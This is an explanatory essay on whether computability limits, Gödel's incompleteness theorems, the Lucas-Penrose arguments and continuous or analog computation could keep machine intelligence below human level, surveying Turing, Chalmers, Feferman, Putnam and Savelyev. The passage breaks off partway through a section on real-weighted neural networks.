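# Could the Physics of Computation Keep Machines Below Human Intelligence?

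## What would it mean for physics to hold machines below human level?

Digital computers work by following instructions in small steps. Much work on artificial intelligence (AI) assumes that enough of the right steps could do any mental work a person can do. Some physicists, philosophers and biologists disagree, basing their argument on the physics of the brain rather than the faults of any particular program. They think the brain uses something that no digital computer has or could practically have, such as laws of nature that cannot be computed, quantum states, continuously varying signals or living tissue. If one of these views is right, machine intelligence may be limited to below human level. Here, "human level" means performance equal to skilled people across the full range of mental work, excluding physical work such as plumbing. Such a limit would also affect many scenarios of AI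 catastrophe, which begin with machines that outthink people.

The dispute is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes. He then answered nine objections, listed in *Notes on Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, that range from theology to extra-sensory perception. Several have modern versions. One is that theorems of logic limit machines but supposedly not people, which later writers developed into an argument from Gödel's theorem. Another is that the nervous system varies continuously, while a digital computer changes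 in discrete steps. A third is that a machine would feel nothing.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

To say what computers can never do, we need a definition of a computer that will not go out of date. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based one on a person calculating on paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each either blank or bearing one symbol. It scans one square at a time, and its current condition and the scanned symbol determine what it does next. It can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition. Turing's first example has four conditions and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, which is possible because the definition puts no limit on tape or time.

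Turing also showed how to write any such machine's table of rules as a string of symbols. A suitably designed second machine, given that string on its tape, will compute whatever the first would have computed. This "universal" machine is the ancestor of the general-purpose computer, which can be given a new job by changing its program instead of its wiring. It is also why one abstract device can represent every digital computer. A function (a rule that assigns an answer to each question of some kind) is *computable* if some Turing machine can work out each answer in a finite number of steps, and *non-computable* otherwise.

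Non-computable functions exist, and the standard example is the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever. Is there a general method that takes any program, together with its input, and always reports correctly whether the program will finish? No Turing machine can do this, and the proof is short enough to give in full. It runs as follows in Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*:

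1. Suppose that a halting checker exists.
2. Use it to build a program *q*. Given the text of any program *p*, *q* runs the checker to find out whether *p* would halt when fed its own text.
3. If the answer is yes, *q* goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, *q* stops at once.
4. Now feed *q* its own text. It halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so the checker cannot exist.

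(The usual credit to Turing needs some qualification. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the 1936 paper contains neither this problem nor this proof, though it does prove an equivalent problem undecidable. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in 1952 and Martin Davis supplied the name in 1958.)

The theorem shows that no single method can decide whether *every* program halts, but many individual cases are easy. The review *Quantum Computing* gives the instruction "while x > 2, divide x by 1", which never ends if x starts above 2. A person sees that at a glance, and a simple program could detect it too. So people's ability to often spot an endless loop is no evidence that they can do something non-computable.

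### From the clerk to the physical world

The Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing proposed independently in the 1930s, is the claim that a Turing machine can work out whatever a person could work out by following fixed rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), following fixed rules means using a method that has finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, requires only pencil and paper, and demands no insight or ingenuity. In 1936 a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate this way. Logicians accept the thesis partly because several very different attempts to define rule-following picked out the same functions.

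But the arguments of 1936 cover only what a clerk with a pencil can do, and nothing follows from them about other physical systems, such as a magnet, a star or a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the gap with an imaginary machine that performs its first operation in one moment, the next in half a moment, the next in a quarter, and so on, so that after two moments it has performed infinitely many. Such a machine could solve the halting problem. It would write "0" on an answer square, imitate the program in question, and change the 0 to a 1 if the program ever stopped. After two moments, the square would show the answer. A device that computes something no Turing machine can is called a *hypercomputer*. Hypercomputers are logically possible, so only physics could rule them out.

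*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) disputes this account of what the thesis originally meant. It accuses Jack Copeland, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, of narrowing the thesis to human calculation so that it will survive if machines turn out to hypercompute. But this dispute is about history and terminology. Even if the broader reading is the traditional one, someone still has to show that physical systems obey it.

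The *physical Church–Turing thesis* holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, gave the best-known version, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which requires *perfect* simulation. An ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate the continuous systems of classical physics, because it has only countably many possible inputs and a continuous system has a continuum of states. A common weaker version of the thesis requires only simulation to any chosen accuracy. Deutsch wrote that the principle is empirical, and that there is "no a priori reason" for physical laws to respect the limits of algorithms. He noted that even addition is possible only because the laws of physics happen to permit devices that add.

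Is the physical thesis true? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question. There is, however, a theorem that shows what a sceptic would have to deny. The logician Robin Gandy proved a version of it in 1980, and Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, restate it from five assumptions:

- The laws are the same everywhere.
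- They are the same at all times.
- A finite region can be in only finitely many states.
- Influences travel at a limited speed.
- At the start, everything outside some finite region is quiet.

If space is divided into equal cubes, each cube has finitely many possible states, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. The law of motion therefore fits into a finite table, which a Turing machine can apply as often as necessary. Arrighi and Dowek show that dropping any one of the assumptions allows non-computable behaviour.

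The assumption of finitely many states is the most doubtful, because in quantum theory even the simplest system has infinitely many. Arrighi and Dowek instead assume, among other things, that a measurement on a finite region has only finitely many possible outcomes, and they prove a quantum version of the theorem. Their proof does not show that nature satisfies the assumptions. But if someone thinks that brains can compute things Turing machines cannot, it is fair to ask which assumption fails in the brain.

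A quantum computer works on quantum states, in which a single component can hold a blend of 0 and 1. Deutsch found that it computes exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine, though it does certain tasks faster. Arrighi and Dowek observe that a person could follow everything a quantum computer does with pen and paper, by multiplying matrices, but only very inefficiently. *The quantum measurement problem and physical reality* gives the slowdown as exponential. Describing 300 quantum bits in general takes 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, so the difference in speed can be enormous. If the brain were a quantum computer of this kind, it still could not compute anything a Turing machine cannot, and engineers can build quantum computers too.

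The bare postulates of quantum theory also allow a process that outputs the answers to the halting problem, as Michael Nielsen pointed out. Arrighi and Dowek explain that this does not contradict Deutsch, whose result covers quantum machines that work by finite steps, not everything the mathematics permits. Appealing to quantum theory is therefore not enough for a theory of non-computable thought, which needs either an exotic process of this kind or some new physics.

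### Three kinds of ceiling

Physics might make a task impossible for machines in principle, because the task is non-computable. More memory, faster chips or more time would not help. The task would require a hypercomputer, a machine that can compute functions no Turing machine can.

A task might also be computable but impossible in practice because it takes too many steps. For example, the schoolbook way to check whether a logical formula is true whatever its variables stand for is to write out every combination of true and false and test each one. Ten variables give 1,024 rows. Three hundred give about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (around 10^80), and no improvement in hardware will make it possible to test them all. But a better method might make the task feasible. Programs often settle formulas of that size by skipping nearly all of the table, so the fact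 that one method takes too many steps doesn't show that every method would.

Finally, the steps might be manageable in number but require more energy or hardware than anyone could pay for. This limit rises as engineering improves and budgets grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) distinguishes it from the first kind by comparing familiar machines. A laptop would take decades to do what a supercomputer can do in minutes, whereas a pocket calculator cannot, even in principle, do some of the things a laptop does.

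These are easy to confuse. Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, estimates that an atom-by-atom simulation of a brain would have to track trillions of trillions of atoms, which is far beyond any realistic amount of computing power. If that is right, such a simulation is out of reach, but that is no reason to think that anything in the brain is non-computable.

### What a ceiling argument has to establish

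Whatever the proposed ingredient, an argument for a ceiling has to establish four things:

1. The brain uses some process X.
2. X is what makes people able to do the mental work in question.
3. Machines cannot use X.
4. Nothing else that machines can use will do the same job.

Evidence for the first claim tends to get the most attention, but it shows little on its own. The brain uses many things, such as blood, that nobody thinks explain how people prove theorems. Someone also has to show that the ability depends on X in particular.

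Whether machines can use X depends on what counts as a machine. Turing admitted only digital computers to his test, partly to exclude cases such as a person grown from a single skin cell. A critic may well show that digital computers cannot use X, but if X is a physical process, engineers might one day build a device that can, perhaps with quantum or analog components or cultured cells. The ceiling would then apply only to digital computers, not to machines in general.

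The requirement most often left without an argument is that nothing else will do the job. Flight shows how this requirement can fail. A critic of flying machines in 1890 could have correctly said that birds stay up by flapping feathered wings and that no workshop can produce living flight muscle. It would not have followed that no machine could ever carry a person through the air, because a fixed wing with an engine provides lift and thrust in another way. Aircraft still cannot land on a twig, so an alternative need not reproduce everything the original can do. The example proves only that the requirement *can* fail, and whether it fails for thinking has to be determined case by case. In 1950, Turing allowed that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does".

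Showing that the mental work is non-computable would not establish the fourth claim for actual people. Over a lifetime, a person takes in a finite amount of information, to the precision that the senses can register, and gives a finite number of responses. A Turing machine can store any finite table of questions and answers, so some Turing machine would match any given person's lifetime of answers, even if non-computable physics had produced them. A strict in-principle ceiling therefore has to concern idealised people with unlimited time, as arguments from Gödel's theorem do. If such people could answer every instance of the halting problem, no digital method would ever match them. For actual people, the table would be absurdly large and nobody could fill it in, so the dispute is over whether a program of reasonable size exists and whether anyone can find it.

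### Simulation, performance and consciousness

Two distinctions prevent much confusion. The first is between *simulating a brain*, which means reproducing its physical processes step by step, and *matching human performance*, which means doing tasks as well as a person by any internal process.

The usual argument that machine intelligence is possible in principle is that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including the brain, so a computer could simulate a brain and then do what the brain does. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects this argument on the grounds that the simulation would require the initial quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This is a very strong objection to running such a simulation. But the simulation argument was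 meant only to show that nothing in principle rules out machine intelligence, and AI developers do not build their systems by copying brains atom by atom. If the argument fails, there is one less reason to think human-level machines are possible, but showing that they are impossible would take a further argument.

Turing gave a small example of the difference between simulating a machine exactly and performing like it. A differential analyser was an analog calculating machine whose answers were slightly inexact. A digital computer could not predict exactly what a given analyser would print when asked for the value of π. But it could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

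The second distinction is between performance and consciousness, meaning felt experience. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought people could find out how well a machine did in his test without solving the mystery first. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) calls consciousness and intelligence "in principle orthogonal", meaning that either could vary without the other. It adds that the features that indicate consciousness, according to theories of it, overlap closely with those that general intelligence seems to need. The two may therefore arrive together in practice. Even so, proving that computers cannot feel would not prove that they cannot plan, persuade or do research.

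Some recent work conflates the two. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that if consciousness has real causal power over the physical world, no system that only computes can replicate "the full causal profile of a conscious human agent", and it concludes that computation alone cannot produce general intelligence. It also grants that in a wide range of practical settings, the output of large language models (AI systems trained on text) is indistinguishable from that of competent people. A consciousness that moves matter could in principle make a difference to what people can do, so the conditional deserves to be taken seriously. But performing as well as a person requires much less than a person's full causal profile, just as an aircraft can fly without most of the causal profile of a goose. To show that consciousness puts a ceiling on machine intelligence, one would have to identify mental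 work that depends on being conscious, and then show that nothing unconscious could do it as well.

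## Does Gödel's theorem show that mathematicians do what no computer can?

The best-known argument that human thought is non-computable comes from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of fixed rules for proving statements of arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. If people can see that the statement is true anyway, they seem to do something no rule-following machine can. John Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued this way in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has defended the same conclusion in two books. Most logicians think the argument fails, but they disagree about where, and Penrose's last version is much harder to fault than Lucas's original.

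### The theorem and how it works

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of inference stated so exactly that a computer could check whether a string of formulas is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A system "proves" a statement if a proof of it exists in the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

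Let F be a formal system that contains PA. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that if F is consistent, then a certain true statement of arithmetic, G(F), has no proof in F. (On a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, F does not prove its negation either.) The construction, which Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, sets out in detail, runs as follows:

1. Give every formula, and every finite sequence of formulas, its own number. Statements about formulas and proofs then become statements about numbers.
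2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can express the relation "y is the number of a proof in F of formula number x".
3. Write a formula that amounts to "no number y is the number of a proof in F of formula number g", where g is the number of that very formula. This is G(F).

The third step isn't circular, though it looks circular, because a formula can describe its own number without containing it written out. Chalmers (1995) shows how in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. If a formula with a blank has number n, then diag(n) is defined as the number of the formula produced by putting n in the blank. The formula "formula number diag(_) has no proof in F" has a number too, which we can call m. Putting m in its blank gives "formula number diag(m) has no proof in F", and the number of this new formula is, by definition, diag(m).

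So G(F) is true exactly if F does not prove it. Suppose F did prove it. Then some number would encode the proof, and a calculation in F would confirm this, so F would also prove the negation of G(F) and be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, G(F) has no proof in F and is true.

This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside PA, so F proves the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which a consistent F cannot do. A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Most of the dispute about minds depends on the conditional that F proves.

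The theorem applies to computers because every program that prints theorems corresponds to a formal system, and every formal system to such a program. Penrose prefers a version about programs alone. Suppose that program A takes two numbers, q and n, and halts only if program number q would run for ever on input n. A is a reliable detector of endless loops, though it may miss some. Running A on the pair (n, n) depends on only one number, so some program, say number k, does the same computation on input n. Now let n be k. If A halted on (k, k), program k would halt on k, but A halts on (k, k) only if program k runs for ever on k. So A never halts on (k, k), which means that program k runs for ever on k. We have worked this out, but A cannot detect it. Penrose (1996), in a reply to critics, calls any claim that a particular computation never halts a *P-sentence*. G(F) is equivalent to one, because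 it amounts to saying that a search for a proof of G(F) would go on for ever.

### Lucas's argument

In outline, Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system F.
2. A machine that models a mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, because minds can.
3. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
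4. A person standing outside the system can see that G(F) is true.
5. The machine is therefore not a complete model of the person's mind.
6. The same goes for every other machine.

Turing had already replied to an argument of this kind in 1950. He granted that each machine gets some question wrong, but argued that people make mistakes too, and that a person who finds one machine's error has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who thinks the mind is a machine, first specifies a machine, and Lucas then produces a sentence it cannot prove. The mechanist may replace the machine, but the new one will also have a sentence it cannot prove.

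Giving the machine its missing sentence as a new axiom leaves it with another sentence it cannot prove. If we add G(PA) to PA, the stronger system, PA₁, proves G(PA) in one line but cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G(PA₁). Adding G(PA₁) gives PA₂, and so on. A program can do this without help, and we can combine the axioms from all the infinitely many stages into one system, PA_ω. But a finite rule still generates the axioms of PA_ω, so it is a formal system with its own Gödel sentence, and adding that sentence starts the process again. Lucas concluded that, however often the machine is extended, a mind can see the truth of a sentence the machine cannot prove.

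It isn't clear that a person would do better than a machine at this. The stages continue past the ordinary counting numbers into the infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond infinity, and describing the next stage takes ever more ingenuity. Turing proved in 1939, as Feferman recounts, that repeating the step far enough, along suitable descriptions, yields every true P-sentence. In 1962 Feferman obtained every truth of arithmetic by repeatedly adding a stronger principle. Neither result gives a mechanical method, because no algorithm fixed in advance can handle all the ordinals involved. Someone who always knew how to continue would outdo every machine, but nobody has shown that people always would know. Chalmers suggests that the step just beyond a machine's reach may also be just beyond ours.

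Adding a system's Gödel sentence to it can produce a contradiction, even if the system is consistent. One of Feferman's examples starts with PA and adds the negation of G(PA), which amounts to the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". The resulting system, F, is consistent because PA cannot refute that axiom, so G(F) is true. But adding G(F) to F gives a system that proves F is consistent, and hence that PA, which is part of F, is consistent. This contradicts the axiom that PA is inconsistent. To add Gödel sentences safely, a person therefore needs to know more about a system than that it is consistent.

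### Who knows that F is consistent?

The weak point in Lucas's argument is step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F proves this conditional too. To go beyond the machine, the person has to know that F is consistent. That seems easy for PA, which most mathematicians trust completely, but F is now supposed to capture everything a person could ever prove, and it might be as complicated as a brain.

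Chalmers asks what we should expect if a formal system F captured our reasoning and were *sound*, meaning that it proved only truths. We could not prove G(F), but we could prove that G(F) is true if F is consistent. If someone showed us F, we could not establish that it is consistent. None of this conflicts with anything we know about ourselves.

Lucas saw the difficulty. "At best", he wrote, "we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are." He then argued that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency, because people withdraw contradictions when they notice them, and because thinking would be pointless if they didn't assume that they were broadly consistent. These reasons are decent but informal, and the second incompleteness theorem rules out only a proof of consistency within the system. So a machine could also rely on informal evidence, such as never having run into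 a contradiction.

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, Benacerraf (2003) accuses Lucas of using "prove" in two senses. The machine cannot derive its Gödel sentence from its axioms by its rules, but neither can Lucas. If Lucas does something else, such as giving an informal argument, someone still has to show that Gödel's theorem prevents the machine from doing the same. Benacerraf also argues that no conclusion about minds follows from the mathematics without philosophical premises.

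Lucas accepted the point about premises. In the same rejoinder, *Satan stultified* (Lucas, 1968), he described his argument as a "schema of disproof" for any particular version of mechanism, which works only if the mechanist first specifies a machine. But a mechanist can coherently hold that a person is some machine or other and that nobody knows which, and this gives Lucas no system to find a Gödel sentence for.

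The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system proves everything, whereas people are selective about what they assert. He regarded their contradictions as mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, rather than part of how they normally operate. He also considered a machine that rejects the longer proof whenever it has proved both a statement and its negation, but he thought this rule too arbitrary to count as reasoning.

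That is a fair answer to the suggestion that people are thoroughly inconsistent, but it does not deal with machines that revise their conclusions in more sensible ways. Putnam (1995), in a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, pointed out that a program that simulates mathematicians who sometimes change their minds must also be allowed to retract its conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem is not about such programs.

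### Penrose's first argument

Penrose's version in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) concerns the methods of mathematicians as a community, which avoids the odd question of whether one person could know their own private program. It runs roughly like this:

1. Mathematicians accept a proof because they can see that its steps are valid. They do not follow rules that they have no hope of understanding.
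2. If their methods amounted to an algorithm, they could therefore know the algorithm and see that it is sound.
3. They could then see that its Gödel sentence is true, which the algorithm cannot establish.
4. So their methods do not amount to an algorithm.

*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) concludes more cautiously that mathematicians do not find mathematical truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, and Putnam accepts it given some assumptions that he calls reasonable. But mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

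Putnam explains how this could happen, using the example of a program that simulates an idealised mathematician and, when printed, fills a volume the size of the New York telephone book. We might be able to recognise every rule the mathematician relies on as sound, and the program might generate exactly those rules. We could still be unable to tell that it does, because we can't take in the program as a whole. In step 2 of his argument, Penrose wrongly infers that if we understand each proof, we also understand whatever produces the proofs.

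In *Shadows*, Penrose argued that it would be strange if a rule we could not justify always led to results we could justify. He assumed that we could break the program into axioms and rules of inference and inspect them one at a time. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain would look nothing like a list of axioms and rules. A theorem of logic guarantees that an equivalent set exists, but one of its "rules" might be as complicated as the original program, and we would learn no more by inspecting it than by inspecting the program.

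Penrose's remaining objection is that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, because it would have to be right about questions that ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot settle, and none of our ancestors survived by settling such questions. He finds it more believable that natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computable. It is plausible that selection favoured a general capacity, but such a capacity can be computable and still be useful in settings where it never evolved. The claim that it is non-computable therefore needs separate support, and the only support offered is the Gödelian argument itself.

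He also argues that if engineers build a mathematical robot, the procedures they use must be knowable, even if the finished robot is too complex to understand. In principle, one could then work out from those procedures which theorems the robot would come to regard as beyond doubt. That is right, but one can know how a system was built without knowing that everything it will ever assert is true.

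The logician Feferman found computational models of the mind extremely implausible, so he had no motive to resist Penrose's conclusion. He listed technical errors in Penrose's book and judged that they did not by themselves undermine its case. But he still thought the argument did nothing to support the view they shared. One of his reasons was that mathematicians need not grasp the truth of everything in F to accept that F is consistent. They can instead prove that F is consistent if some other system is, and find that other system easier to trust.

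### Penrose's second argument

Most reviewers of *Shadows* overlooked another of its arguments, which does not require anyone to inspect F and recognise that it is sound. Call the mathematician Ann, and let "Ann is F" mean that F captures every method of proof she could in principle accept.

1. Suppose that Ann is F.
2. Ann's methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "Ann is F" added as an axiom. Adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound too.
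3. The Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But Ann has just established G(F′) from the supposition that she is F. F′ contains all her methods and that supposition, so F′ should be able to prove it.
6. This is a contradiction, so Ann is not F. The same reasoning works for any other F.

Chalmers at first read the argument as showing that Ann could not *know* that she is F. Even that would be awkward for AI, since it would mean that nobody could discover which program they were. Penrose replied that Ann only has to consider what would follow *if* she were F. He concluded that she is not any formal system she could know of, which is a stronger claim than the one Chalmers had considered.

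Chalmers found no simple mistake in the argument. He decided that the problem was step 2, where Ann is certain that her own methods are sound, and he supported this with a proof suggested by Daryl McCullough. Suppose Ann can reason about her own beliefs, can draw ordinary inferences, and is certain that she believes no contradiction. The diag device yields a sentence G that is equivalent to "Ann does not believe G". Ann can reason that if she believed G, she would believe that she believed it, and would also believe that she did not, because that follows from G. She is certain that she believes no contradiction, so she concludes that she does not believe G. This is what G states, so she concludes that G is true and now believes it. Believing G leads her into the contradiction she has just described, so her certainty that she is consistent has made her inconsistent. The proof never mentions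 computers, so it applies whether or not Ann is a machine.

Penrose answered that this proves too much, since mathematicians do trust their methods. His solution was to limit the kinds of statement that Ann's certainty applies to. A hypothetical non-computable being that asserted every true P-sentence and nothing else could privately trust all its assertions without contradiction. The troublesome sentence G is not a P-sentence, so the being would never have to assert or deny it.

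This is a good reply to Chalmers, but it shows what Penrose assumes. If a being is computable, the statement that it is consistent is a P-sentence, because it says that a search through the being's proofs will never turn up 0 = 1. The restriction therefore protects non-computable beings from Chalmers's argument, but not machines. Two assumptions still cannot both be true: that people's methods of proof are computable, and that people can establish, with the certainty of a proof, that those methods never go wrong. Penrose keeps the second, but others need not accept it. Mathematicians have good reason to be confident in their methods, and a machine could be confident for the same reasons. Penrose's argument needs a stronger kind of certainty, and mathematicians have been wrong before. Naive set theory seemed obvious to the people who used it, but it turned out to be inconsistent.

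Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, raises a different doubt. Penrose's procedure takes the description of a machine and returns a sentence, and a program could carry out each step. It is hard to see how following such a procedure could show that the person following it is non-computable. Savelyev credits the philosopher Peter Koellner with finding the specific error.

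### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". A Diophantine problem asks whether an equation such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 114 has a solution in whole numbers. Such a problem is "absolutely unsolvable" if no proof the human mind could conceive would settle it.

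Suppose a sound finite machine can prove exactly what people can in principle prove. Its Gödel sentence is then true, but people cannot prove it. That sentence is equivalent to the claim that some Diophantine equation has no solution, so people can never determine whether that equation has one. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny that such a machine exists.

The theorem does not settle which half is true. According to Savelyev, Gödel doubted that any problem was absolutely unsolvable. Penrose recalls that as a student in the early 1950s he too was disturbed by the idea that human reason could never reach some mathematical truths. But it would hardly be surprising if creatures with finite brains had some limits. By Penrose's account, Gödel could not rule out a "theorem-proving machine" that matched mathematical intuition perfectly and that people might even find, but could never prove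 sound. This is the same possibility as Putnam's telephone book.

Even the disjunction depends on what it means to call a mind a finite machine. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who wrote that this is "certainly not obvious." A Turing machine might represent a mind in many ways, and the theorem applies only once someone has specified how.

### Can the argument manage with weaker assumptions?

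In *Non-computability of human intelligence*, Savelyev (2018) tried to avoid assuming that people are sound in all their mathematics. In his thought experiment, a subject sits in a sealed room with a very fast computer. An experimenter gives the subject a program and claims that it computes whatever the subject will answer with the computer's help. The subject must run one computation equivalent to the program's prediction for this occasion, and then name a whole number. If the computer returns a number, the subject will refute the claim by naming the next whole number.

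If the subject simply ran the program, it might never finish, because it has to predict someone who is waiting for its result. The subject reasons that the program cannot return a number, because the subject would then name a different one and make the prediction false. So the subject runs only the part of the program that covers what happens when the computer returns nothing. If that part quickly produces a number, the subject answers with that number plus one. If it doesn't, the subject answers at once, sooner than the program's timing allows. In either case, the experimenter's claim is false.

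Savelyev concludes that a subject who behaves like this cannot be both computable and right about which computation matches the prediction. The subject has to be reliable only about that one choice, which is much less than being sound about everything. But the subject also has to assert this reliability as part of the reasoning, and Chalmers objected to exactly that kind of self-certification. Savelyev acknowledges the objection and writes that anyone who presses it can read the theorem as showing that either some human beings are not computable or no human being who meets its conditions is sound. The theorem also applies to a robot in the same room, which would turn out to be wrong about its choice, and nothing in the set-up shows that a person would be right.

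His 2022 paper deals with Putnam's point about programs that can withdraw their earlier statements. A statement of arithmetic is *stable* if the machine outputs it at some point and never withdraws it. For example, a machine could output, for every Diophantine equation, the statement that it has no solution, then test more and more whole numbers and withdraw the statement if it finds a solution. Its stable statements would cover exactly the equations that have no solution. An ordinary program can do this, but no program could print a list of exactly those equations without ever withdrawing an entry.

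Penrose's defence was that individual mathematicians make errors, but the errors are correctable, and what matters is the ideal that mathematicians strive for. He wondered how computational creatures could have access to a non-computable ideal. The equation-testing machine gets such access by guessing and correcting itself. At any given moment it cannot tell which of its remaining assertions are permanent, but mathematicians might be in that position too. Even if the idealised output of mathematicians were non-computable, it would not follow that anything in their brains is non-computable.

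Savelyev proves versions of both incompleteness theorems for these self-correcting systems and applies them to everything humanity would ever produce in arithmetic if it continued without end. Suppose that this output includes PA and that humanity never settles on a false claim that a number with some checkable property exists. Then either some process in the human brain is non-computable, or there is a particular truth of arithmetic that humanity will never prove. This is a sharper form of Gödel's disjunction, and it allows for human error much better than Lucas's argument did. It depends on an axiom linking the physics of brains to the computability of humanity's eventual output, and on the expectation that human knowledge converges on the truth. The result doesn't determine which alternative is true, but Savelyev writes that anyone who insists on computability should accept an absolute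 limit to human reason.

### What would a sound argument predict?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* says that if Lucas were right, it would be impossible even in principle to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people. But a machine can lack one human ability and still be better at mathematics. Lucas himself expected machines to outdo people in many respects, and he admitted that the question they fail on is "rather niggling". He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction of valves and relays might one day have a mind of its own, though he would no longer have called it a machine.

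The argument does not identify any theorem that machines will fail to prove. The Gödel sentence that F cannot prove can be added to F as an axiom to form a stronger system, and every truth of arithmetic is an axiom of some sound system. Which truths are missing varies from machine to machine. So the argument does not imply that computers will never settle a particular famous conjecture, and no list of theorems proved by AI could refute it.

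The argument from Gödel's theorem also does not concern the theorems that mathematicians usually prove. Most published proofs start from accepted axioms, and a program that printed every consequence of those axioms would eventually reach each of these theorems. According to Feferman, most everyday mathematics needs only fairly weak axioms, and it appears that all the mathematics used in science can be done in a system that is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. If mathematicians had a non-computable ability, it would show in the choice of new axioms, which is not what most of them work on. The program that prints every consequence is limited by time, and Gödel's theorem does not address how quickly a person or a machine can find a proof. A machine that took a day to find a proof that would take a person ten years would be the better mathematician for most purposes, even if the person could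 prove more given unlimited time.

Savelyev writes that nothing in his 2018 paper contradicts the hypothesis that, for any human judge and any limited time, some Turing machine could pass as a person. Penrose, however, expects sensitive enough questioning to expose, in most cases, a computer that lacks real understanding. He argues that a table of stored answers would be impossibly large, and that whoever compiled the correct answers would need understanding to do it. Neither point applies to a program that computes its replies instead of looking them up.

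## Can continuous or chaotic physics do more than a digital computer?

A digital computer stores every quantity as a finite string of digits. Voltages, chemical concentrations and positions seem to vary continuously, so writing one down exactly could take infinitely many digits. The brain works with such quantities, and perhaps it uses the digits that a computer leaves out. Some theorists have proved that idealised continuous systems can compute things no Turing machine can. Others make the more modest claim that digital computers cannot faithfully imitate chaotic systems, even if those systems compute nothing beyond what a Turing machine can, because tiny differences in them quickly grow into large ones.

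### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

The best-known continuous hypercomputer is a small neural network. Siegelmann and Sontag studied such networks in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994). Each network has a fixed number of simple units, and each unit holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step, a unit multiplies the other units' numbers and any input by fixed *weights*, then adds the results and a constant. The total becomes its new number, but totals below 0 are set to 0 and totals above 1 are set to 1. The network receives and produces only strings of 0s and 1s, so any computing power beyond a digital computer's has to come from what happens inside it.

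If every weight is a rational number (a ratio of whole numbers), these networks can do exactly what Turing machines can. If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can do far more. For any set of yes-or-no questions, including the halting problem, some network of about a thousand units answers every question correctly, though for most sets the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the question. Networks that must answer in a reasonable time are still more powerful than Turing machines under the same limit, but Siegelmann and Sontag thought it unlikely that they could quickly solve NP-hard problems, the hardest standard problems in computer science.

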